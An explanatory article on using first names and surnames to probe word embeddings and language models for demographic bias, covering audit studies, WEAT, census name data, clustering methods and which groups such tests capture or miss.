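# Probing AI systems for demographic bias with names: which groups first names, surnames and frequency cut-offs capture or miss

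## How are names used to test an AI system for bias?

Name-based probing tests an AI system for bias by comparing how it treats names that people associate with different demographic groups. A tester gives the system two inputs that are identical except for a personal name, such as the same job application from Emily Walsh and from Lakisha Washington, and compares the outputs. If the outputs differ by more than chance would produce, over many applications and many names, then the names caused the difference, because nothing else changed. The tester usually also attributes the difference to the group that each name suggests, here White and Black women in the United States. This second step is an inference, and its strength depends on which names the tester picked. Most testers pick names from US census and birth records, so the method works best for the groups that US officials count.

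### From résumés to language models

Social scientists developed the method to test human employers for bias. Researchers in Britain were sending out matched written applications by about 1970, and the best-known American study came three decades later. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés with randomly assigned names in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with White-sounding names received callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, compared with 6.45 percent for those with African American-sounding names. An extra year of work experience raised the callback rate by about 0.4 percentage points, so a White-sounding name increased callbacks about as much as eight extra years of experience.

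The two economists searched the birth certificates of babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979 for first names with the highest ratio of frequency in one racial group to frequency in the other. They then asked thirty people in public places in Chicago about each name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not see them as distinctively African American, even though they were in the birth records.

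Name tests moved from employers to software through word embeddings. A word embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that a program learns from a large body of text by tracking which words appear near each other. Words used in similar ways end up close together. Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases* describes each word as a point in a 300-dimensional space, with words of similar meaning at nearby points. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Names have vectors too. If newspapers print a certain name mostly in crime reports, its vector will lie near those of words about crime.

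In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan turned this into a test in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They started from the Implicit Association Test, which times how fast people sort words into paired categories. Someone who sorts faster when flowers are paired with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairing is reversed presumably associates flowers with pleasantness. An embedding has no reaction times, so the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, uses cosine similarity instead. It needs two sets of target words, X₁ and X₂, such as European American and African American names, and two sets of attribute words, A₁ and A₂. As an example of attribute sets, *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) gives pleasant words such as "health" and "love" and negative ones such as "war" and "death".

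Each name x first gets a score of its own, its average similarity to the pleasant words minus its average similarity to the unpleasant ones:

$$a(x) = \operatorname{mean}_{w \in A_1} \cos(x, w) \;-\; \operatorname{mean}_{w \in A_2} \cos(x, w)$$

The test statistic is the total for one set of names minus the total for the other:

$$S = \sum_{x \in X_1} a(x) \;-\; \sum_{x \in X_2} a(x)$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that "Emily" has an average similarity of 0.30 to the pleasant words and 0.20 to the unpleasant ones, while "Lakisha" has 0.22 and 0.24. Subtracting gives Emily a score of 0.10 and Lakisha a score of −0.02, so with one name on each side, S is 0.12. If both sets of names had similar scores in an embedding, S would be near zero. To check whether a difference could be due to chance, testers reshuffle the names between the two sets many times and count how often a random split produces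 a difference at least as large.

Caliskan and colleagues ran such tests on a model trained on text from the web and reproduced a range of biases known from the human test. European American names scored as more pleasant than African American ones. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) supports that result with larger sets of emotion words, but reports no clear difference in sentiment between men's and women's names.

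A WEAT score needs careful interpretation because it is a comparison of comparisons. Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) point out in *What are the biases in my word embedding?* that a large score can come from a strong association between one group and its words, from a strong association between the other group and its words, or from a mix of positive and negative associations. Names with other meanings also cause problems. This kind of embedding has a single vector for "May", whether the word is a woman's name, a month or a verb. Swinger and colleagues therefore removed such names, including "Virginia", before using an algorithm to sort the rest into groups.

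The WEAT suits embeddings in which every word has one fixed vector, but in later language models a word's vector changes with the sentence around it. *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings* (2023) describes how Kurita and colleagues adapted the test by putting the names and attribute words into sentence templates. Templates can also be used to test chatbots, in a method much like the résumé experiment. The tester writes a prompt, which is the written request a user gives to a chatbot, perhaps asking what salary to offer an applicant. The tester then fills in the applicant's name with names from each group and compares the answers.

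Names can be tested more directly on a model than on an employer, because a model that keeps no memory of earlier requests can receive the same résumé twice with only the name changed. An employer might well notice the duplicate, so Bertrand and Mullainathan sent each advertiser up to four different résumés and relied on random assignment to even out the differences between them. A model's answers may still vary from run to run and with small changes of wording, so a single pair of answers is weak evidence. A usable test needs many runs, several phrasings and a good number of names for each group.

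### Signalling a group and guessing a group

Researchers also use names to estimate the race of real people when it wasn't recorded, which is easy to confuse with probing. In probing, the tester gives the model a name as a cue, meaning a signal of group membership, and the applicant is invented, so there is no actual race to estimate. By contrast, someone checking whether a lender turned down more Black applicants may have loan files with names and addresses but no race. BISG (Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding) estimates each applicant's race by combining the racial make-up of people with the same surname with that of the place where the applicant lives. BIFSG adds the first name. This reasoning has a long history at the Census Bureau. *Demographic Aspects of Surnames from Census 2000*, by Word, Coleman and colleagues, cites a list of Spanish surnames that two demographers compiled for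 the 1980 census using Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence.

A tester can leave out ambiguous names, but an analyst estimating the race of real people has to include everyone, such as the 2.4 million Smiths in the 2000 census, of whom 73 percent were White and 22 percent Black. Birth records tie the names Maurice and Jerome to Black families, so they would help an analyst guess the race of a real man from Massachusetts, but too few listeners made that connection for the names to work as cues. The accuracy of BISG or BIFSG on real people is therefore no evidence that a list of probe names works, because the system under test has to associate the names with the group.

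### What American records contain

Four kinds of record supply most of the names.

| Source | People covered | Names | Group information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security baby names | Newborns, by year of birth | First | Sex at birth; no race or ethnicity |
| Census surname tables (2000, 2010, 2020) | Everyone in the census with a usable name | Last | Race and Hispanic origin |
| Census first-name tables (2020) | Everyone in the census with a usable name | First | Race and Hispanic origin in one table, sex in another |
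| Voter files of some southern states | Registered voters | Full names | Race as the voter reported it |

Before April 2026, the regular federal tables gave race for surnames but only sex for first names. Anyone who wanted first names by race needed another source, such as the Massachusetts birth certificates Bertrand and Mullainathan used. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) filled much of this gap, with 53,615 first names and 156,621 last names, each with at least 100 bearers. The Bureau's previous figures on first names were from 1990. According to the Bureau's *First Name Data From the 2020 Census* (2026), the 1990 list came from a follow-up survey rather than the census itself. Word and colleagues put that sample at about 3 percent of the population.

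The two federal sources of first names describe different people. The Washington Times (2026) compared them for 2020 and found that the leading boys' names were Liam, Noah and Oliver in the Social Security list, but Michael, John and James in the census. A first name therefore suggests an age as well as a sex, and a tester who puts names from recent births on the résumés of forty-year-olds introduces an unintended difference in apparent age.

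The census files also contain no combinations of first and last names, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026), so they cannot be used to find what share of people named Lakisha Washington are Black. Voter files can be used for this because they list each voter's full name and self-reported race. But only some states, including Florida, Georgia and North Carolina, ask for race on the registration form, and the files leave out children, non-citizens and anyone else who has not registered.

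### Distinctive names and common names

Two quantities describe how closely a name belongs to a group. Distinctiveness is the share of a name's bearers who belong to the group, P(group | name). Prevalence within a group is the share of the group's members who bear the name, P(name | group). Bayes' theorem connects them:

$$P(\text{group} \mid \text{name}) = \frac{P(\text{name} \mid \text{group}) \times P(\text{group})}{P(\text{name})}$$

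Because the formula divides by the name's overall frequency, a rare name can be highly distinctive and a very common one can be barely distinctive. The figures that Word and colleagues published for the 2000 census show how much a name's frequency and distinctiveness can diverge. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts and percentages.

| Surname | Bearers in 2000 | Group | Distinctiveness | Bearers per 10,000 members of the group |
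|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 2,376,206 | White | 73.3% | about 93 |
| Yoder | 44,245 | White | 98.1% | about 2 |
| Williams | 1,534,042 | Black | 46.7% | about 225 |
| Washington | 163,036 | Black | 89.9% | about 46 |
| Garcia | 858,289 | Hispanic | 90.8% | about 235 |
| Barajas | 32,147 | Hispanic | 96.0% | about 9 |

Williams was the most common surname among Black Americans, but slightly more of its bearers were White (48.5 percent) than Black, so the name alone gives close to even odds that a bearer is one or the other. Garcia is unusual in being both common and distinctively Hispanic, which makes Hispanic surnames much easier to use in bias tests than Black ones.

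In news coverage of the 2026 release, someone almost certainly mistook a ranking of surnames by distinctiveness (the share of a name's bearers who belong to a group) for a ranking by prevalence. The Commercial Dispatch's *Asian surnames have been the fastest growing in the US* listed Yoder, Friedman, Schwartz, Weiss and Krueger as the most frequent surnames of White Americans. But in 2000 about 43,000 White people were named Yoder and about 1.74 million were named Smith, which was still the country's most common surname in 2020. Yoder had the highest White share of the 1,000 most common surnames in 2000, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *Hispanic Surnames Rise in Popularity* (2017) put that share at almost 98 percent in 2010. After "John", the newspaper's list for American Indians runs Lowery, Hunt, Sampson, Jacobs, the same order in which Word and colleagues had ranked the surnames with the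 highest American Indian share. Newsday deleted the paragraphs from its version of the story, with a note that they rested on "misinterpreted data".

Bertrand and Mullainathan ranked first names by their prevalence in one group divided by their prevalence in the other. That ratio ignores the sizes of the groups, so it can be high even for a name that is a poor indicator of group membership. In 2000, Williams was about 5.7 times as common among Black people as among White people, but White people outnumbered Black people by almost six to one, so the name had about as many White bearers as Black ones. The surnames they used for Black applicants were Jackson, Jones, Robinson, Washington and Williams. Nationally, only Jackson and Washington had a Black majority, so the first names must have provided most of the information about race. The problem is worse for small groups. If a group makes up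 1 percent of the population, a name has to be 99 times as common inside the group as outside it for half of its bearers to be members.

A name is a good cue if it is distinctive to a group, but a list's coverage, the share of a group whose names are on it, depends on how common those names are. Common surnames cover some groups much better than others. In the 2020 census, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States* (2026), the ten most common surnames within each group covered 14.2 percent of Hispanic people but only 4.4 percent of White people. The Washington Times reported that covering a quarter of each group takes 35 surnames for Hispanic people, 45 for Asian people, 50 for Black people, 160 for American Indians and 334 for White people. Coverage by first names differs similarly by sex. The ten most common men's names cover 16 percent of men,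 while the ten most common women's names cover a little under 8 percent of women.

Lists of equal length therefore cover very unequal shares of the groups they represent, and choosing distinctive names shrinks those shares further. Bertrand and Mullainathan conceded that their results might not hold for the average African American, who may not have such a racially distinct name, although they noted that the first names they used were quite common among Black Americans. Distinctive surnames can cover a far smaller share of a group. Among the 1,000 most common surnames in 2000, the ten most distinctively White, from Yoder to Haas, belonged to about 0.3 percent of White Americans.

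## Which groups appear when first names are sorted by a model's own associations?

In all the tests described so far, a person first decides which groups to compare. Any group that person overlooks goes untested, and a tester who works from US records will mostly think of the groups in those records. Swinger and colleagues give caste as an example, since an American expert may never think to check whether an embedding is biased against certain Indian last names. In their 2019 study, they therefore gave an algorithm an unlabelled list of first names, had it group the names by their vectors, and had it search for words unusually close to each group. They looked up the sex, age and race of people with those names only afterwards.

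They ran the algorithm on three word embeddings that were free to download. Word2vec (2013) was trained on about 100 billion words of Google News, fastText (2018) on 600 billion words of web text, and GloVe also on web text. Chatbots no longer use embeddings of this kind, so the associations below describe only these three older embeddings. The study still helps show which groups names capture or miss, because later researchers have seldom derived their groups from the data.

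### How the algorithm sorts names and picks words

The first names came from Social Security birth records for 1938 to 2017, excluding any name with fewer than 1,000 births. To remove names with other common meanings, the researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish names from other frequent words by their vectors, then dropped the 20% of names that looked least like names. That left about 6,300 names in word2vec.

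The researchers then divided the names into groups with k-means, a standard clustering method. It places a chosen number of centers among the vectors, assigns every name to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its names, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The researchers chose twelve centers. A handful is enough to show some demographic differences, and a larger number gives finer distinctions, so their choice still affects which groups appear. K-means also assigns every name to a cluster, even when the fit is poor, so a cluster can include many names that don't fit it well.

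The same method sorted the 30,000 most frequent lower-case words into 64 categories, many of them recognizable topics such as food, occupations, sport and crime. Within each category, the algorithm assigns every word to the name group whose center is closest, and then picks the three words most strongly tied to each group. The strength of the tie is a score:

$$\sigma_{ij} = (\bar{X}_i - \mu)\cdot(\bar{A}_{ij} - \bar{A}_j)$$

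Here X̄ᵢ is the average vector of the names in group i, and μ is the average of the twelve group averages. Āᵢⱼ is the average of the three words picked for that group from category j, and Āⱼ is the average of all the words in the category. The algorithm first scales every name and word vector to length one, so the product of two averages is simply the mean cosine similarity between their members. Multiplying out the brackets gives four such similarities:

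$$\sigma_{ij} = \bar{X}_i\cdot\bar{A}_{ij} \;-\; \mu\cdot\bar{A}_{ij} \;-\; \bar{X}_i\cdot\bar{A}_j \;+\; \mu\cdot\bar{A}_j$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that a group of names has a mean similarity of 0.40 to three food words and 0.30 to food words in general, while the average group has 0.25 for both. The group is 0.15 closer than average to the three words, but it is also 0.05 closer than average to food words in general. The score is the first difference minus the second, or (0.40 − 0.25) − (0.30 − 0.25) = 0.10.

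Each group has its own score, which avoids some of the ambiguity of a WEAT result. But the scores are still relative, so if all twelve groups were equally close to words about crime, they would all score zero.

The best three words out of several hundred will look strongly associated even in random data. To test whether the associations could be due to chance, the researchers randomly rotated all the name vectors together and left the word vectors in place. This preserves the names' arrangement relative to one another but destroys any alignment between names and words. After each of 10,000 rotations, the algorithm picked the best words again and recalculated the scores. The p-value of an association is, in effect, the share of rotations with a score at least as high as the real one.

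Twelve groups and 64 categories give 768 possible associations. Even if none were real, about 38 would pass an ordinary 5 percent significance threshold. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sets a stricter cut-off so that on average no more than 5 percent of the reported associations are false. They reported 235 associations in word2vec, of which about a dozen could be false.

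### The twelve groups in word2vec

The algorithm did not use any of the percentages in the table below. The researchers calculated them afterwards from US government sources, according to *What are the biases in my data?*, a Microsoft blog post by study co-author Adam Kalai.

| Typical names | Female | Mean birth year | Black | Hispanic | Asian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amanda, Renee, Erika | 98% | 1983 | 4% | 4% | 3% | 89% |
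| Janice, Jeanette, Mattie | 98% | 1968 | 8% | 4% | 3% | 84% |
| Marquisha, Latisha, Tyrique | 89% | 1978 | 48% | 3% | 1% | 47% |
| Mia, Hillary, Penelope | 85% | 1982 | 10% | 9% | 11% | 69% |
| Kayla, Carsyn, Aislynn | 78% | 1993 | 2% | 1% | 1% | 95% |
| Kamal, Maryam, Rohan | 65% | 1991 | 7% | 4% | 32% | 56% |
| Daniela, Lucien, Marko | 59% | 1985 | 4% | 9% | 4% | 83% |
| Miguel, Violeta, Yareli | 56% | 1986 | 2% | 70% | 8% | 21% |
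| Yael, Shai, Yehudis | 40% | 1989 | 5% | 10% | 5% | 79% |
| Randall, Dashiell, Jordan | 27% | 1981 | 10% | 3% | 4% | 83% |
| Dashaun, Jamell, Demetrius | 5% | 1984 | 32% | 5% | 3% | 59% |
| Keith, Gabe, Stan | 4% | 1976 | 6% | 3% | 5% | 86% |

The clearest ethnic group is the one around Miguel and Violeta, which is 70 percent Hispanic. The two groups with large Black shares are much more mixed. One is 48 percent Black and consists mostly of women's names, while the other is 32 percent Black, majority White, and almost entirely men's names. "Black clusters" is reasonable shorthand for them, since the words tied to both include terms from the history of civil rights and segregation, but each cluster's associations are with a mixed set of names.

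Kamal, Maryam and Rohan belong to a group of South Asian and Muslim names. The group is 32 percent Asian and 56 percent White, probably in part because federal statistics at the time counted people of Middle Eastern descent as White. The words the model associates with the group include halal, rupees, mosques and several cricket terms.

The group that includes Yael and Shai looks like any other mostly White group in the race columns, but the words associated with it are kosher, hummus, bagel, rabbis, synagogue and shekels. Its roughly 125 names, 2 percent of the list, are evidently Israeli. Kalai wrote that the cluster, which included several family members' names, was a surprise because there are so few Jewish people. No federal table of names has a column for Jewish people. Clustering can therefore reveal a group that officials never counted, as long as they recorded its names.

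The words "shekels", "lakhs" and "dirhams" associated with these name clusters presumably come from news about Israel, India and the Gulf. The clusters therefore reflect international news coverage of people called Yael or Rohan, most of whom may not be American. These associations are real in the embedding, but they may be weak evidence of how the same news treated Indian Americans or Jewish Americans.

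### Did people recognize the associations?

The researchers asked US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, whether the associations matched common stereotypes. Many workers didn't know the names. In a qualifying exam, they had to match 36 names, three from each group, to the right groups. Guessing would give about 8 percent correct. Only the 37 percent of workers who got more than half right went on to judge the associations.

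These workers then saw sets of three words and matched each set to a name group, represented by five typical names, based on society's stereotypes rather than their own beliefs. They had about eight groups to choose from on average. The researchers did not ask directly whether an association was a stereotype, because people can convince themselves that almost any pairing is justified. The workers' most common choice matched the algorithm's 65 percent of the time, compared with roughly 12 percent for guessing.

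| Embedding | Significant associations | Agreement with workers | Rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 235 | 72% | 35% |
| fastText | 160 | 80% | 38% |
| GloVe | 442 | 48% | 24% |

The agreement figures cover only the twelve highest-ranked tests for each embedding. Some of the associations that workers rated most offensive linked the Hispanic names to illegal immigration and drug trafficking, and the mostly male names of the 32 percent Black group to charges of robbery and assault. Others were slurs, which the researchers partly masked in print.

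That is good evidence that the algorithm picks up stereotypes Americans know, but weaker evidence about the rest of its output. When the workers disagreed with the algorithm, the association may have been noise or a prejudice from another country that few Americans would recognize, and their answers don't show which. American workers are also least able to judge the groups that an American expert would overlook.

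The associations would remain even if names were removed. In word2vec, "hostess" is closer to "volleyball" than to "cornerback", a position in American football, while "cab driver" is closer to "cornerback". Swinger and colleagues checked 2,713 such combinations of word sets, and in 99 percent of them the words were associated with each other as the name groups predicted. A program that matches résumés to jobs could therefore favor one group based on the sports applicants list, even if the résumés contained no names.

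### The missing Asian American group

Even when the researchers asked for many more clusters, no cluster of first names represented a demographically significant Asian American group. In word2vec, the cluster of South Asian and Muslim names came closest, and the next highest Asian share in any cluster was 11 percent. Americans of Chinese, Korean, Vietnamese, Filipino or Japanese descent had no recognizable cluster. The researchers did find a largely Asian cluster when they used surnames, and they suggest that Asian Americans' naming practices may explain the difference.

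The explanation is plausible, given how embeddings work. "Kevin" has a single vector, which reflects the training text about all Kevins. If a small share of them are Korean American, the text about them has little effect on the vector, and K-means will group the name with Keith and Stan. Birth records narrow the list further because they cover only births in the United States. The given names of people who immigrated as adults are on the list only if enough American parents also chose them.

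Later researchers faced the same shortage of distinctive names. In *SODAPOP*, An, Li and colleagues (2022) wanted about 80 first names for each combination of race and gender, and chose them using data on how people with each name describe their own race. They could require that at least 90 percent of a name's bearers belong to the group for White and Black names, but had to lower the threshold to 80 percent for Hispanic names and 70 percent for Asian names.

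A group's size alone does not determine whether it appears. Israeli and Jewish Americans had a cluster, while Asian Americans had none despite being a far larger population. Few people who aren't Israeli or Jewish are called Yehudis or Shai, and the news used such names in distinctive contexts, whereas a great many Asian Americans have first names that are also common in other groups.

The results also depend on the embedding. The study's appendix repeats the clustering in GloVe, with almost the same list of names and again twelve clusters. No GloVe cluster was more than 15 percent Black, whereas one in word2vec was 48 percent Black. The Israeli names had no clear cluster of their own in GloVe either, and Yair, an Israeli name, is among the typical names of a cluster with Amina, Rani and Safa. Even Black Americans, who are one of the largest minorities in the country and have many distinctive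 first names, can fail to appear as a group, and someone who looked only at the GloVe clusters might conclude that their names do not stand apart.

A missing cluster can hide real differences in treatment. *Name of Thrones* reports that language models rank East and Southeast Asian students as higher in status when they have Western first names, and that the effect is strongest for girls. A test that sorts first names alone would miss this difference, because these students' names fall into other clusters and the students have no group of their own.

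### Is finding no bias evidence that there is none?

Swinger and colleagues write that finding no biases in an embedding with their algorithm is evidence for a lack of bias, and could serve as a "green light" for engineers. They also caution that the method may miss biases against small minorities and against any group whose names are not clearly different from other people's, and they were unsure how well it could capture bias against non-binary people.

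Whether the remark holds depends on the group, and Bayes' theorem shows why. Finding nothing changes the odds of bias by this ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{nothing found} \mid \text{bias})}{P(\text{nothing found} \mid \text{no bias})}$$

As an example with invented figures, the algorithm might miss a real bias 20 percent of the time for a group with its own cluster, and report nothing 95 percent of the time when there is no bias. Finding nothing is then about 0.21 times as likely if there is bias as if there is none (0.20/0.95), so someone who put the probability of bias at 50 percent should lower it to about 17 percent. For a group without a cluster, the algorithm finds nothing whether or not the embedding is biased, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50 percent.

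So the remark is right for Hispanic first names in word2vec but wrong for Korean American ones. An engineer would take a green light to cover the whole embedding, and the remark is too strong for that.

The researchers' trial fits this reading. They ran the algorithm on a version of word2vec that Bolukbasi and colleagues had altered to reduce gender bias. First names still separated by gender, but the most heavily male groups no longer had any significant associations. This is meaningful because the algorithm had found associations for similar groups in the original embedding. The result applies only to gender, however. The altered embedding still contained a cluster that was 49 percent Black, associated with words about robbery and assault, and one that was 72 percent Hispanic, associated with words such as "undocumented".

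### Open-ended tests of language models

Later work with names in language models has mostly kept the open search for associations but gone back to choosing the groups by hand. In *SODAPOP*, an early example, An and colleagues used Social IQa, a collection of multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations. Each question describes a scene, asks about a person in it and offers one right answer and two wrong ones. The researchers put names from eight groups into the scenes (European American, African American, Hispanic and Asian women and men). A language model then generated new wrong answers by changing up to three words of the right one, so the vocabulary was not limited to a preset list.

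They gave the resulting questions to BERT, a 2018 Google language model that they had trained further on this task, and counted how often it chose wrong answers containing a particular word. For each word, they compared two groups of names by dividing the difference between the groups' rates by the average of the two rates. If the model chose wrong answers containing "violent" 51 percent of the time with one group's names and 49 percent with the other's (invented figures), the relative difference would be 0.02/0.50, or 0.04.

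The study built 19.2 million questions from 220 names and 50 scenes. Answers containing "violent" worked slightly better with African American women's names than with European American women's, with a relative difference of 0.039. The gaps were wider in one scene, where "vicious" and "brutal" reached about 0.07 for the African American names, and "educated" and "caring" worked better with the European American names by similar amounts. These effects are small but far too consistent to be chance.

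An and colleagues also tested how well the model's errors separated one group of names from another. They recorded each name's success rates for 443 words, then used K-means to divide the names into two clusters based only on those rates. The clusters matched the real groups 90 percent of the time for European American and African American women, but only 64 percent for African American and Asian women. For Asian women and Asian men the figure was 52 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. The model may have had little gender bias about Asian people, or it may have failed to recognize which of the Asian names were women's. An and colleagues warn researchers not to use *SODAPOP* to conclude that a model has no biases, a more careful position than the one Swinger and colleagues took three years earlier.

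Kalai returned to the problem at OpenAI in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generated new replies as if the user had a different first name. A second language model read batches of seven pairs of replies and briefly described possible differences, such as "uses simpler language". It then checked each proposed difference against thousands of pairs, and the researchers kept the statistically significant ones. They compared a fixed set of groups, consisting of two genders and four races.

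Across all kinds of conversation, this search found 20 differences between replies to women's and men's names, 11 between Asian and White names, six between Hispanic and White names, and none between Black and White names. All were slight. The second model judged the reply to the woman's name simpler in 52.1 percent of pairs, where 50 would mean no difference, and the racial differences were within about one point of 50. Eloundou and colleagues say it is unclear whether the search found fewer racial differences because the chatbot had less racial bias or because the second model was poor at detecting it. Their doubt is justified, because when that model rated harmful stereotypes, its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.86 for gender but only 0.34 for the Hispanic comparison.

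This search found more differences in the comparison involving Asian names than in any other racial comparison, although Asian Americans were missing from the 2019 study's first-name clusters. The two studies used different models and measures, so their counts aren't comparable. Still, the lack of a cluster is no reason to skip a group, because researchers may find differences when they supply the names themselves.

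Choosing groups by hand also creates gaps. In *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, Pan, Raj and Zhu (2025) had models write tens of thousands of short stories set in 87 kinds of place. They identified the characters by a name or another description and collected the traits the models gave them. They found hundreds of associations for every identity, including "entrepreneur" for Black characters and "medical professional" for Asian ones. Their four racial categories were Asian, Black, Middle Eastern and White, which left out Hispanic people, the clearest ethnic cluster in word2vec. Even this open search therefore could not find associations with Hispanic names.

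Two other studies also start from fixed categories. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) uses a model's own associations to find names for given groups, the reverse of Swinger and colleagues' approach. Its researchers wrote descriptions such as "Arab person", turned them into vectors, and kept the 40 first names closest to each of five groups. Every group therefore gets 40 names, including groups that would never have formed a cluster on their own. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) asked six models to fill blanks in sentences with one of two first names. Over 300,000 responses, the models tended to choose names that were older, more popular, whiter and less stereotypically male. Of the attributes the researchers chose to measure, gender had the largest effect and race the smallest.

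The nearest recent counterpart to the 2019 algorithm uses a language model to choose what to test. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave a model 30 sample applications for each of three tasks (hiring, lending and university admissions) and asked which attributes might influence a decision. Their program then wrote pairs of applications that differed in one proposed attribute and used them to test seven models from 2025 for biases that the models did not mention when explaining their decisions.

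In hiring, the program found such a bias favoring women in five of the seven models, and one favoring Black-sounding names or affiliations also in five. The effects were about 3 to 5 percentage points, in the opposite direction from the callback gap in Boston and Chicago. The program also found biases on attributes that earlier researchers had not tested on these applications, such as command of Spanish. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the program cannot detect a bias that the proposing model never suggests, although people can add their own suggestions. Since that model is given only 30 applications per task, a small group may well be absent from all of them.

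## Why do surnames reveal groups that first names miss?

Swinger and colleagues ran the same algorithm on surnames, again with twelve clusters, and found the Asian cluster that was missing among first names. Its most typical names were Yu, Tamashiro, Heng, Feng and Nakamura, and it contained 393 others. The researchers took the surnames from the 2010 census table, kept those with at least 1,000 bearers and dropped names with other common meanings, as they had with first names. About 19,500 surnames remained in word2vec, roughly three times the number of first names.

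| Typical surnames | Number of surnames | Black | Hispanic | Asian | White | Some associated words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moser, Persson, Wagner | 3,040 | 1% | 2% | 1% | 94% | pretzels, potato salad |
| Stein, Zucker, Avakian | 780 | 2% | 3% | 1% | 93% | kosher, rabbis |
| Boyer, Lasher, Stoudt | 3,018 | 3% | 2% | 1% | 92% | pumpkin, log cabin |
| Romano, Klimas, Pecoraro | 1,421 | 1% | 6% | 1% | 91% | mozzarella, pizzeria |
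| Murphy, Nagle, Dillon | 670 | 4% | 3% | 1% | 90% | pint, whiskey |
| Cantrell, Maness, Newcomb | 2,449 | 8% | 2% | 1% | 86% | pecans, grits |
| Gauthier, Medeiros, Lafrance | 761 | 8% | 4% | 1% | 85% | maple syrup, province |
| Burgess, Hatton, Patten | 2,823 | 12% | 3% | 1% | 81% | cider, barrister |
| Gaines, Derouen, Rodgers | 1,784 | 34% | 3% | 1% | 60% | segregation, civil rights |
| Lal, Haddad, Mensah | 428 | 15% | 7% | 28% | 46% | saffron, rupees |
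| Mendez, Aguillon, Jurado | 1,918 | 1% | 80% | 5% | 12% | tortillas, pesos |
| Yu, Tamashiro, Nakamura | 398 | 1% | 3% | 79% | 11% | noodles, yuan |

Most of these clusters follow ancestry. Eight of the twelve are more than 80 percent White and have similar figures in the race columns, but the surnames and the words near them separate families of German, Italian, Irish and French Canadian origin fairly well. The mostly White first-name clusters differed mainly by sex and age.

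The surname cluster around Stein and Zucker reveals associations with American Jews, a group that has no column in the census data. The first-name cluster around Yael and Shai mostly reflected news about Israel. The words near the surnames include "kosher" and "synagogues", but also "venture capitalist", "hedge fund managers" and "insider trading", which sound much more like stereotypes about American Jews. Many American Jews have widespread first names such as David or Sarah, so a test of first names would mostly miss them. The surname cluster is not purely Jewish, since Avakian is Armenian. The Mechanical Turk workers also judged only the first-name associations, so nobody knows how many of the surname associations they would have recognized.

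One cluster includes Lal, Haddad and Mensah, which are typically Indian, Arab and Ghanaian surnames, and no racial category has a majority in it. The algorithm presumably grouped them because newspapers use them in similar contexts. The nearby words include "lakhs", "dirhams", "fatwa" and "chargesheet", a police term in Indian English. Swinger and colleagues gave caste bias as an example of something an American expert would overlook, but this run could not have exposed it because Indian surnames did not have their own cluster.

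The words associated with the Asian cluster include "baht", "ringgit", "prefecture" and "migrant workers", so much of the text behind these vectors was probably about people in Asia, not Asian Americans.

### Inherited surnames and chosen first names

Swinger and colleagues suggest that naming practices explain the difference, citing E. D. Wu's 1999 article in the journal *Names*, "They Call Me Bruce, But They Won't Call Me Bruce Jones". Parents choose a first name for each child and can pick one that is popular with their neighbors. A couple from Seoul may call their American daughter Grace, but her surname will normally still be Kim. An immigrant family can therefore adopt the majority's first names within one generation and keep a distinctive surname for many more.

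In the United States, common first names change much faster than common surnames. Smith, Johnson, Williams, Brown, Jones, Miller, Davis and Wilson were among the fifteen most common surnames in both 1790 and 2020, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States Has Changed*, although the population grew more than 84-fold over that period. By contrast, the most popular names for newborns in 2020 differed greatly from the most common first names in that year's census.

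Surnames also keep traces of the language they came from. For example, surnames ending in "dez" are often Hispanic, and names starting with "zh" are more likely to be Chinese (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026, *ℓBISG*). Researchers have used such patterns for decades to find groups that records do not identify. *ℓBISG* cites lists of distinctive surnames for American Jews from 1983 and for Asian Americans from 2000, as well as a 2010 study that checked surname lists for South Asian and Chinese people in health records.

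First names also vary by sex and generation, and these differences can hide differences in ancestry. In a side experiment, Swinger and colleagues sampled first names in proportion to how many people had them, instead of counting each name once. Most of the clusters then simply split by gender and age, and one could consist entirely of people named Michael. Surnames have almost no such variation, so an algorithm that sorts them into twelve clusters can use nearly all twelve to separate names by origin. This can't be the whole explanation, because no Asian American cluster of first names appeared even when the researchers asked for many more than twelve clusters.

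The comparison somewhat favors surnames, because they came from a census that included immigrants, while the first names came from birth records that leave immigrants out. If the first-name list had included more names such as Xiuying or Minh, an Asian cluster might have formed there too. The 2020 census table of first names covers immigrants and would allow a fairer comparison.

*What's in a Name?* (2019) combined the first name and surname of each person in a collection of biographies into a single vector, then sorted the vectors into twelve clusters. One cluster consisted mostly of Asian names. Others were mostly White and female or mostly White and male, so the combined vectors kept the gender information from the first names. The Asian cluster suggests that adding the surname can be enough to reveal the group, but this evidence is fairly weak because the researchers identified the cluster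 by reading through it and gave no percentage.

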